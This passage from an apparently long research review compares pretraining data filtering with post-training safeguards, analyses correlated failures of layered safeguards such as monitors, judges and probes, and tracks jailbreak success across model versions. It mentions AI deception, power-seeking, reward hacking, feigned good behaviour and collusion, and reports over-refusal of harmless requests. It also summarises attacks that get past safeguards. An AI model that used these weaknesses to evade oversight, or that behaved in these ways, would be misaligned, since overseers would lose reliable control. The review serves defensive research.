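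The advantage of filtering appeared after further training. Filtered models resisted 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good training material than to run more steps.

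Filtered models still answered the questions well when the prompt included the relevant research abstract, so a model with web search could look up what filtering had removed. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using information supplied this way. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but no combination worked when testers both retrained the model and supplied the information.

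The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could leave sensitive biology out of the model and give trusted researchers access to a separate database, which it could change without retraining.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, expecting this to protect the model better than filtering. It brought no convincing improvement, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their test scores.

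### Why safe data may not make a safe model

Removing harmful text worked much less well when the aim was to change behaviour. Maini and colleagues scored web text from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then instruction-tuned each model on data that included refusals and fine-tuned it on maths problems. After this, the attack success rate was 38.8% for the model pretrained on ordinary web text and 43.8% for the one pretrained only on text scored 0. They think the second model had never learned how to respond to harmful material because it had not been trained on any.

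O'Brien and colleagues suggest how to reconcile this with their own result. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove them. A tendency to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on them, and a model can learn it from many kinds of text. This is a guess, but it would explain why filtering helped with virology and not with general compliance.

Even facts removed from the training data can come back if a model can infer them from what remains. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world of invented drugs and health effects. They removed text that named a drug for causing a given harm but kept text that described each drug's effects, since patients need to know about side effects. Given a harm, the models could often still name a drug that causes it. After harmless fine-tuning, 43% of requests for a harmful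 drug succeeded. Removing the descriptions of harmful effects as well brought that rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

Those models had only 135 million parameters and learned only about imaginary medicine. Still, the experiment shows why it is hard to decide how much to filter. A filter narrow enough to keep useful science may leave enough clues to reconstruct the missing fact. O'Brien and colleagues chose a broad filter and found no loss of unrelated abilities, though they acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

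### Teaching safe behaviour during pretraining

Maini and colleagues got better results by changing harmful text instead of deleting it. They rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and added short moral lessons. They also put warning tags into unsafe passages. These are the attack success rates after the final fine-tuning on maths, with each row adding to the one before:

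| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags | About 8% |

Before post-training, attacks succeeded 44% of the time against the ordinary base model and 11% of the time against the safety-pretrained one. Instruction tuning then brought the rate close to zero for all the models. The gap reopened after a little training on maths, so a developer that tested only right after instruction tuning would have wrongly concluded that the early work had achieved nothing.

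Maini and colleagues found similar scores on standard tests of ability and no increase in refusals of harmless requests. But when Li and colleagues later tested the released model, it scored 13% on a test of following instructions, compared with 27% for their own ordinary model, and refused to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan. The two models had different post-training, so the pretraining may not be the cause.

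*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used the same methods to test timing, again with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. The researchers introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, and used only safe text before that point. They trained a fourth model on safe text alone throughout. The paper plots attack success rates but doesn't tabulate them, so the comparison below only ranks the models. The 0% model repeats the design of Maini and colleagues, whose figures give some idea of how large the rates are.

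| When the researchers tested the model | Safest start with ordinary generation | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | About 20% | 0% |

In ordinary generation, the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely candidates. SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and, at each step, discards the half most likely to produce a warning tag next. This works only if the model has learned to predict the tag wherever text becomes harmful, and a 0% start gives it the most training in doing so. A simple classifier also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when it used the internal activations of models with the earliest start.

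Ordinary generation doesn't use those predictions, so safety depends on the model's own habits. The researchers suggest that these habits become more ingrained if the model has already learned language and general facts, but they didn't test this. Under ordinary generation, the base model that had seen only safe text was the least safe of the four.

The best time to start an early safeguard can therefore depend on a decision made late in the pipeline. It also depends on the attack. Against automatically optimised jailbreaks, starting at 20% or 60% was safer than starting at 0% even with SafeBeam, while timing made no noticeable difference with ordinary generation.

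Starting early didn't cause the loss of ability that some people feared. Average scores on standard tests were 37.2% for a 0% start, 36.7% for 20% and 35.6% for 60%, compared with 36.1% for safe text alone. With SafeBeam, models with earlier starts refused slightly more harmless requests, but their answers to the rest were more helpful.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate timing, because a model with a 0% start is trained on 600 billion tokens of the modified mixture, while one with a 60% start is trained on 240 billion. The researchers note that more exposure didn't consistently make models safer, so quantity can't explain the whole pattern. For the results after maths training, they favour a 20% start in the text but 0% or 20% in a caption. The error bars appear to reflect repeated sampling from the same models, not repeated pretraining. Chang and colleagues found that chance differences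 between pretraining runs can reverse a comparison of data recipes, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Waiting until the end of pretraining

A developer doesn't have to choose between starting safety work on the first day of pretraining and waiting until the weeks after it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how models are affected by training on text about AI, which often describes machines that deceive people or seek power. They suspected that a model told to act as an AI assistant might imitate the machines it had read about.

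Researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one harmful action that would serve many bad goals. In one scenario, the model could make its successor loyal either to the developers or to its own values. On questions drawn from articles, the ordinary base model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI reduced this rate to 31%. Adding synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%. Adding the same amount about badly behaved AI increased it to 51%.

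The researchers had written the synthetic documents around those same questions, which could have made the benefit look too large. But on textbook questions, for which they wrote no documents, the good examples still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, and the bad examples made no difference.

Part of the effect survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples 9%. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on bad behaviour early may make it easier to suppress in post-training. The good examples did not prevent training on narrow bad behaviour from making a model misbehave more broadly.

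The comparison of timing is more useful for deciding how to divide effort. Adding good examples throughout pretraining left a harmful-choice rate of 13.2% after post-training. Adding about a tenth as many during one billion extra tokens, after 550 billion tokens of ordinary training, left a rate of 15.2%. A developer could therefore revise the late examples and try again without repeating the whole run. OpenAI's plan to add examples of safe behaviour by agents, announced after the Hugging Face incident, might be testable in the same way.

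The late version also lost slightly less ability. The average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 45% for the model with good examples throughout and 47% for the model with them only at the end. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining runs, so differences of two points may be due to chance.

### Doing both

Li and colleagues offer the clearest test of whether early and late work can replace each other. They inserted a short safety verdict after every passage of up to 100 words in the pretraining data, and ended the text there if the passage was unsafe. This was meant to teach the model to check its own output as it writes and stop when the text becomes harmful. They tested models of 1.7 billion parameters with these "safety reflections" in the pretraining data, the post-training data, both, or neither.

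The first results column covers tests in which the tester supplied the opening words of the model's answer. The other two cover automatically optimised prompts on two sets of harmful requests. All figures are rates of harmful compliance, as judged by another model.

| Where the model learned to reflect | Supplied opening | Optimised prompts, DirectHarm4 | Optimised prompts, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
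| Neither stage | 64% | 21% | 36% |
| Pretraining only | 65% | 22% | 60% |
| Post-training only | 18% | 5% | 7% |
| Both | 7% | 3% | 2% |

A developer who can do safety work at only one stage should choose post-training. By itself, the post-training work removed more than 70% of the harmful compliance in the first column, while the pretraining work removed none. Adding reflections to the pretraining text had helped before post-training, cutting the base model's attack success rate from 9.9% to 2.9%. Li and colleagues think the habit of reflecting didn't carry over because ordinary post-training data was too different from the pretraining text.

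Once the late work was in place, the early work, pretraining reflections, removed more than half of the remaining harmful compliance. The reflections would have looked worthless if the stages had been ranked by what each achieves alone.

The model's abilities barely changed. It averaged 46.8% on general tests, compared with 47.6% for the ordinary model, and followed instructions slightly better. The main extra cost was labelling 100 billion tokens of text. Labelling less often might save money, but in smaller models, longer gaps between reflections generally made attacks more successful.

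Learning the habit in both stages also made it last longer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples soon erased reflections learned only in post-training, but left a compliance rate of 7% when the model had learned them in both stages. This result depended on two later controls. The developer mixed a very small number of its own post-training examples, such as 30, into the customer's data and changed the prompt format so that the model began by reflecting. Without those controls, compliance rose to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning, and from zero to about 21% after harmless fine-tuning. The combination might suit a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but it won't protect downloaded weights.

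### What would an equal-cost comparison need?

None of these studies gave early and late safety work the same budget, and several made the late work weaker than it could have been. Li and colleagues used only half of their post-training data because more post-training might have obscured the effects of pretraining. Tice and colleagues used post-training safety examples that mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, while their test covered deception and power-seeking. Examples aimed at those problems might have closed some of the gap.

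Maini and colleagues compared introducing tags during pretraining with introducing them only during fine-tuning, and found attack success rates of about 8% and 30%, respectively. But the first model was also trained on tagged examples during fine-tuning, so this compares tagging at both stages with tagging at one. The second model also seems to have had ordinary pretraining, without the rewritten passages, refusals or moral lessons, so the tags may not account for the whole difference. These designs can show that pretraining matters, but not that another dollar does more good there than later in the pipeline.

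O'Brien and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison because they tested filtering against one of the strongest post-training methods available. But they compared how well the methods worked, not how much protection each provided for the same money. Their classifier accounted for less than 1% of the computation used in training. The full filtering run took about 2,900 GPU-hours (80 GPUs for a day and a half), while Tice and colleagues put pretraining a model of the same size at around 20,000 GPU-hours. The share of computation may therefore understate the resources filtering needs in practice.

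A fair experiment would compare two models with equal safety budgets, one spent on filtering or rewriting data and the other on more rounds of finding and fixing failures in post-training. It would then subject both models to the same attacks and further training. The budgets should include pay for the people who write and check the data, since this may cost more than computing time.

The answer would still vary between developers. A company that builds ten products on one base model can do the early work once for all of them. Resistance to retraining matters a lot if a developer publishes its weights. It matters less if the developer keeps them secure and allows no outside fine-tuning, though the developer may still want it in case someone steals the weights.

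### Do the results carry over to larger models?

The largest models in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and Tice and colleagues describe theirs as well behind the frontier. Some trends suggest that early work could matter more as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens, instead of whole documents, became more effective with scale. Tice and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's tendency to revert towards its pretraining increases with its size and the amount of data.

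There are also reasons to expect the opposite. The token-filtering researchers warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter or from a handful in its prompt. Li and colleagues tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters and found that learning to reflect in both pretraining and post-training gave the lowest attack success rate at every size. But models that learned only in post-training became much better at recognising unsafe text as they grew, which narrowed one of the advantages of starting early. They suggest that a developer of larger models might add reflections only to the later part of the pretraining data, though they didn't test this.

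Post-training at the leading companies also differs from anything in these studies. Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which they say is now common at those companies. This training could weaken habits learned in pretraining, or teach the reward hacking that OpenAI and Anthropic found in their own models. The tests were mostly short questions or harmful requests, whereas the Hugging Face incident involved agents that worked for long periods and passed messages to one another. A developer may learn very little about how such an agent will behave from a small model's correct answer in a two-option scenario.

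By August 2025, some leading developers had said that they filtered harmful content out of their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged whether the filter had worked.

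## Do several layers of safeguards fail independently?

Li and colleagues got their lowest attack success rates by teaching a model the same habit in both pretraining and post-training. Defence in depth applies this idea to the whole pipeline. Bengio and colleagues count society's ability to resist harm or recover from it as a final layer, after the developer's own protections. They draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, and write that layering "can offer much stronger protection". The amount of added protection depends on how often the layers fail together.

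### How much a second layer adds

Suppose two layers each miss a fraction p of attacks. If they fail independently, p² of attacks get past both. If their failures have a correlation of ρ, the fraction is

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means one layer's failures don't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means both layers miss exactly the same attacks.

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
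|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If failures have a correlation of 0.3, the weaker layers are almost four times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent, and the stronger layers are about 31 times as likely. A developer who multiplies miss rates therefore underestimates the chance of joint failure by a larger factor as the safeguards improve.

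The second layer is still worth having at a correlation of 0.3, because it cuts misses from 10% to 3.7%. But while it misses only 10% of all attacks, it misses 37% of those that get past the first layer. A layer that missed 37% of all attacks, independently of the first, would add just as much protection.

If the layers have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

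### Common causes and hard cases

Layers may fail together because of a common cause, such as a flaw in training data that several of them share. Engineers who assess nuclear plant safety often represent this with the beta-factor model, which divides each component's failure rate into independent failures and events that disable the whole group. Beta is the share from group-wide events. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) attributes the model to Fleming and notes that it is still the default in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics.

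Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks and beta is 0.1, meaning that a tenth of those misses have a common cause that defeats every layer. The common cause then lets through 1% of attacks, and each layer independently misses another 9%. Two layers together miss about 1.8% of attacks, and three miss about 1.1%. Ten layers still miss about 1%, because adding layers doesn't stop the attacks that the common cause lets through.

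*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator, warns that even an unlikely shared cause of failure can account for most of the risk when each safeguard is unlikely to fail on its own. It recommends protections that rely on different technologies, measurements, signal paths or power sources. For AI, the equivalent might be safeguards that use different training data or examine different information.

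Layers can also fail together without sharing a flaw, because some cases are hard for all of them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) cites a 1985 proof of this by Eckhardt and Lee for computer programs written independently by different teams. Suppose a fifth of attacks are hard to detect, and two layers each miss half of the hard ones at random and none of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks. Both miss the same attack 5% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent, and the correlation between their failures is 0.44.

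The reason for the overlap affects whether a third layer is worth adding. In this example, another layer of the same quality would halve the misses again, to 2.5%. If a common cause had produced nearly all of that 5%, the third layer would barely reduce it. A developer who knows only how much two layers overlap can't tell which situation applies.

### Which techniques should fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for aligning AI with human goals against seven failure modes, which are conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They point out that if ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

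Three of the techniques fit easily into the standard sequence of pretraining followed by post-training. They train a model on ratings from people, ratings from another AI, or supervision from someone less capable than the model. Dung and Mai judge that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- The model's abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- The model learns early in training to feign good behaviour.
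- Narrow training makes the model misbehave broadly, as happened with insecure code.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The other four techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. These two share only the last failure mode on the list, according to Dung and Mai's table, so they look like a good pair if developers can make them work together. "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, while iterated amplification has people divide hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs. Both have few failure modes in the table, but they are so expensive or reduce performance so much that companies may not adopt them, which Dung and Mai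 also count as a failure mode.

They conclude that research should often favour a technique that fails under different conditions from existing techniques, even if it fails more often. The formula supports this. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and an independent second layer misses 20%, 2% of attacks get through both. If the second layer misses only 10% but its misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the first layer's, 3.7% get through.

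However, the table is based on Dung and Mai's expert judgement. They ran no experiments and call their analysis exploratory. Techniques that share a failure mode may still fail on different occasions, and the table doesn't estimate how likely any of the conditions are. It also conflicts with the paper's text in places. They warn in the text that AIs trained through iterated amplification may deceive people or collude, but the table marks the technique as avoiding both problems. The analysis is more useful for choosing which pairs of techniques to test than for setting a research budget.

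### Overlap between safeguards for agents

Yang measured overlap between safeguard layers on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command. Safeguards should block 560 of these actions. One layer used 174 rules to search the text of each action for dangerous patterns, and the others used language models as judges.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, and the actual figure was 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their misses were independent, but the actual figure was 5.2%. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges' misses.

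The table shows how many of the 560 dangerous actions got past several combinations. The judges sometimes referred an action to a person, so the columns give separate counts with referrals treated as catches and as misses.

| Safeguards | Missed, if a referral counts as a catch | Missed, if a referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges from one company | 29 | 35 |
| Three judges from that company | 26 | 32 |
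| Those three plus a judge from another company | 5 | 19 |
| Those three plus the rules | 4 | 4 |

The third judge added very little. The fourth looks almost as valuable as the rules if someone reviews every referral and makes the right decision, but much less valuable if nobody does. Buying judges from different suppliers does not reliably make them independent. In another comparison, judges from OpenAI and DeepSeek overlapped about as much as judges from a single company.

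Yang also measures overlap by how many independent layers, with the same average miss rate, would let through as many dangerous actions as the actual layers did. With referrals counted as misses, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four were equivalent to 1.65. The rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

These results don't prove that rules and judges are independent. Yang detected no correlation between them, but a formal test of independence was inconclusive. On a set of risky code from another research team, where every layer missed most cases, the overlap was about halfway between the level expected under independence and the maximum possible. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in areas such as cloud computing, which they weren't written to cover. Yang developed the rules, and the main test cases came from the same project. The tests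 also didn't include attacks adapted to the safeguards, and a strategic attacker would look for actions that both layers miss.

### Refusals and filters

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. One was a guard model, a separate AI that classifies requests and answers as safe or harmful. Two were probes, simple classifiers that read Vicuna's internal activations. The researchers attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests, adapting the attacks to that safeguard, and compared which requests succeeded.

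Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These partly reflect that some requests were easier to get through than others, not just weaknesses the safeguards share. When the researchers ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards, the correlation between the two runs was 0.62. Adjusting for differences in how easy the requests were removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards. On a second model that refused more readily, the adjustment removed only 34%, though attacks succeeded too rarely there for precise estimates.

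Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. Two of them blocked none of the prompts, so their correlation of exactly 1 is not the sign of a shared blind spot that it would normally be. Four of the seven almost always returned the model's original answer unchanged. The guard model did most of the blocking, and a different kind of attack got past it about six times as often as the first. Overlap measured against one kind of attack may therefore be a poor predictor of overlap against another.

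Layers can also be weaker together than their separate test scores imply.

When safeguards wrongly refuse harmless requests, overlap between them reduces the total number refused. Of 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested separately. If the refusals had been independent, the total would have been 81. A layer that works differently from the others may therefore catch more attacks but also refuse more legitimate requests. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. The model without safeguards refused eight.

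A filter adds protection to a model that already refuses many harmful requests only if it catches some that the model would answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested monitors that read the internal activations of 15 models. They set each monitor to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. A monitor that read the activations just before the model's reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%.

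The monitor looks like a useful second layer, but it mostly tracked the model's own decision to refuse. Part of its advantage came from refusals that the researchers' automatic check had missed because of their wording. A monitor that read the activations at the end of the user's request depended much less on the model's decision, but it was less accurate than the first monitor and caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did.

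Mishra and colleagues also cite Karne (2026), who found that guard models and internal monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to flag a request the model had refused as one it had answered. Karne attributes this to explicit wording, which triggers both the filter and the refusal. At the upper end of that range, many of the requests the filter catches are ones the model already refuses.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines the data that developers use to train output filters. In two of the datasets, responses to harmful requests were almost always labeled "safe" if they contained refusal wording. A filter can therefore learn to rely on the wording instead of judging the content. This is a plausible common cause of failure, but it doesn't show how often a model and its output filter fail on the same request.

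Internal monitors appear to add more to an external filter than to the model's own refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. It also reports that combining the probe with a classifier improved detection more than combining two classifiers did. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that adding a language-model monitor to a probe could help even when the monitor was the weaker of the two. These findings are compatible with those of Mishra and colleagues, because a probe can duplicate the model's refusals and still catch requests that an external classifier misses.

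### What to measure before adding a layer

The measurements support a limited form of Bengio and colleagues' case for layering. A layer helps if it catches anything that the others miss, and most of the combinations above caught more than their best member alone. But the measurements don't justify multiplying miss rates to estimate total protection, particularly for safeguards of the same kind.

Nearly all of these studies also compared safeguards that operate while someone is using the model. Bengio and colleagues' layers span the pipeline, so they may have less in common. For example, a data filter and an account monitor use different information and operate years apart. O'Brien and colleagues' combination of data filtering and circuit breaking is a small test of this idea. It still failed when testers exploited the weaknesses of both methods together.

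A new layer adds protection only by catching harmful cases that get past all the existing layers, so a developer choosing between candidates needs to know what share of those cases each would catch. Suppose the present safeguards miss 4% of attacks. Candidate A catches 90% of all attacks but would catch only 30% of those that now get through, which lowers the overall miss rate to 2.8%. Candidate B catches only half of all attacks but would catch 45% of those that now get through, which lowers the rate to 2.2%. B adds more protection, but if it costs twice as much as A, A reduces risk more per dollar.

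A safeguard's own miss rate isn't enough to determine how much it would add to other safeguards. Yang added rules for cloud computing that reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. Every combination of three judges already caught the actions that the new rules caught, so adding the rules to those combinations didn't reduce their misses.

To test whether safeguards fail independently, the developer has to run the same cases through every layer and record every decision, even when an earlier layer would have blocked the case. It should also run them through the model without safeguards, since blocking an attack that would have failed anyway adds no protection. Separate results for each kind of attack would show whether a layer is valuable only against a particular adversary. If a layer refers cases to human reviewers, the developer needs to measure what the reviewers do with them.

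After choosing a layer, the developer has to test the assembled system on both attacks and harmless requests. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), researchers combined four defences for an AI agent's memory, and one defence lost access to the memory and failed on every question. They noticed because it crashed, and they fixed it before the main experiment, but they warn that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

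Strong protection makes all of this harder to measure. In Yang's study, only two of the 560 dangerous actions got past the rules and all four judges, which is too few to compare candidates for a sixth layer. Even if a developer tests 3,000 independent attacks and none succeeds, it can claim with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 0.1%, and that limit applies only to attacks like the ones it tested.

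## Do weak points move from one model version to the next?

A developer that tests all its safeguards together still learns only about the model it tested. Its next model may fail on different requests, so a ranking of weak points can go out of date soon after the developer acts on it. Chang and colleagues found that weak points shifted somewhat even between nearly identical training runs, and successive releases differ much more than such runs do. These shifts are hard to measure because researchers often change their tests between versions too.

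### Three Anthropic models on the same requests

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the same 7,826 harmful requests. Another AI model attacked all three in two ways, using an adaptive search that adjusts to the target's replies and a single attempt at persuasion. Five judge models from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

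The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. The category rates combine both attacks, and some of them are calculated from Franco's counts.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
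| Criminal and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Ethical and social harm | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Attacks succeeded three times as often on Fable 5.1 as on its direct predecessor, Fable 5. The weakest categories also changed. Opus 4.8 did worst on child safety and cybersecurity, while Fable 5.1 did worst on crime and on ethical and social harm, which includes hate speech and harassment.

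The models differed even more in narrower categories. Attacks involving phishing and ransomware succeeded 26.7% of the time against Opus 4.8 and almost never against the Fable models. Attacks involving psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the most robust model overall, but misinformation attacks succeeded against it 21.7% of the time, the highest rate of the three.

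The Fable models have similar rates on child safety, but the success rates of two attack methods moved in opposite directions. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, adaptive search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while persuasion rose from 0.1% to 4.6%. A developer that retested only with adaptive search would have thought it had nearly halved the problem.

### New attackers and new judges

The main weakness of this comparison is that the attacker changed too. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with one open-weight model, then attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer one. The model that guided the adaptive search also changed. A more skilful attacker would have raised Fable 5.1's rates even if Fable 5.1 was no weaker than Fable 5. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, but they belong to different lines of models, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when a developer updates a model.

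Franco gives two reasons to think that the model itself changed. First, a better attacker should have helped both attacks by a similar factor, but success rose 18-fold for persuasion and less than twofold for adaptive search. Second, Fable 5.1 looked safer on child safety under adaptive search, which a better attacker should not have caused. The first reason is open to doubt, because a persuasion attacker has only one attempt and depends heavily on wording it well, so a better attacker might help persuasion more. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

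Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, because it would split the change into two parts:

change in score = (new model − old model, both on the new test) + (new test − old test, both on the old model)

Nobody has run the new attacker against Fable 5, so we don't know how much of the 7.21-percentage-point change for persuasion comes from the model and how much from the attacker. If the new attacker succeeded 3% of the time in that run, 4.63 points would come from the model and 2.58 from the attacker. If it succeeded 7.63% of the time, the whole change would come from the attacker, and the model would not have become any weaker.

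Another part of the difference comes from how often the models reply. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of attempts, Fable 5 to 56% and Fable 5.1 to 76%. Among attempts that got a reply, adaptive search succeeded 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1% of the time, respectively, so most of Fable 5's advantage against that attack disappears. Success rates for persuasion still differ, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%.

Not answering does prevent misuse, so the original rates are still the right ones for estimating how often an attacker gets harmful help. But if a developer tries to make its next model answer more legitimate requests, it could lose some of this protection without changing anything it considers a safeguard.

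The number of judges who must agree can also change which model looks worse. Opus 4.8 would have a higher success rate than Fable 5.1 if one judge's vote were enough (10.39% vs. 9.91%), but a lower rate if all five had to agree (1.37% vs. 4.11%). Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

An earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used three judges and a majority vote. It reported that the strongest adaptive attack on Opus 4.8 worked on at least 11% of requests. With five judges and the stricter rule, the highest success rate for any attack on Opus 4.8 is 8.52%. A reader comparing the two reports could mistake the change in judging for an improvement in the model.

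Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measure how much jailbreaks increase the share of unsafe answers. The average increase was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of their benchmark and 7.57 points in version 1.0. They warn that the drop isn't direct evidence of safer models, because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and automated judges.

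The choice of models may explain much of the drop. In version 1.0, the average increase among the three smaller models was about 21 points, close to the old result. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, which lowered the overall average. Maple and colleagues don't know whether those models recognised the attacks, failed to understand the altered requests, or gave answers that the automated judge misread.

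The judge passed 16.4% of the answers that humans labeled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they labeled safe. The second error rate can't hold across the whole benchmark. If it did, even perfectly safe models would appear to give unsafe answers 37.9% of the time, but the measured rate under attack was only 18.65%. The judge's error rate must therefore depend on the answers it checks. Maple and colleagues suspect that it varies with the answers' length and format, so a new model with a different writing style could get a different score without being any safer or more dangerous.

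### Movement under a constant test

Weak points also move when the test stays the same. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 49 models using PandaGuard, a system they built for testing jailbreaks. They used one model to write the attacks and applied the same standard of success to every target. Newer models weren't consistently safer, and the differences between models grew over time. Some newer models, such as Qwen3, did worse than older ones, such as Qwen2.5. Because the trend covers many developers, it partly reflects which companies released models in each period.

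Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer*, followed successive versions more closely, but they studied insecure code instead of jailbreaks. They tested 32 models from seven families: Google, OpenAI, Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. They compared three stages of each family, such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 short tasks, which covered 31 types of security weakness. Automated tests checked whether each program worked and whether it was secure.

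In every family, the newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than the first. The share of programs that worked but were insecure didn't always fall much, because the models also became better at writing working code. Google's first flagship produced working code 69% of the time, and its newest did so 94% of the time. The share of working, secure code grew by about as much, which left 28% of the newest model's programs working but insecure, compared with 13% for OpenAI's newest flagship.

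These averages don't show that some weaknesses came back. Gemini 2.5 Pro's working code almost never had integer overflows, in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's had the highest overflow rate of any model at the newest stage. GPT-4o's code had no out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory it shouldn't, but code from OpenAI's newest models did. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 types of weakness that were most common overall.

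Other losses were temporary. Qwen 3 Coder, from the middle stage, was clearly the least secure Qwen flagship on six of those 16 types, and its successor recovered on all six. Comparing only the first and newest versions would not have shown these losses.

In one case, Santos de Moura and colleagues found a likely reason for the regression. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek replaced a plain text search with a more flexible kind, which a hostile user can exploit to tie up a computer.

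The number of programs researchers sample for each task can change their verdict on a new version. With 50 samples, the measure identifies tasks on which at least one program works but none is both working and secure. If a model writes working, secure code 2% of the time, a single sample will almost certainly fail, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 will succeed. Extra attempts therefore help the model, unlike in a jailbreak test, where they help the attacker.

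The table shows how much the gap between working code and code that is both working and secure has changed since the family's first flagship model. Negative figures are improvements.

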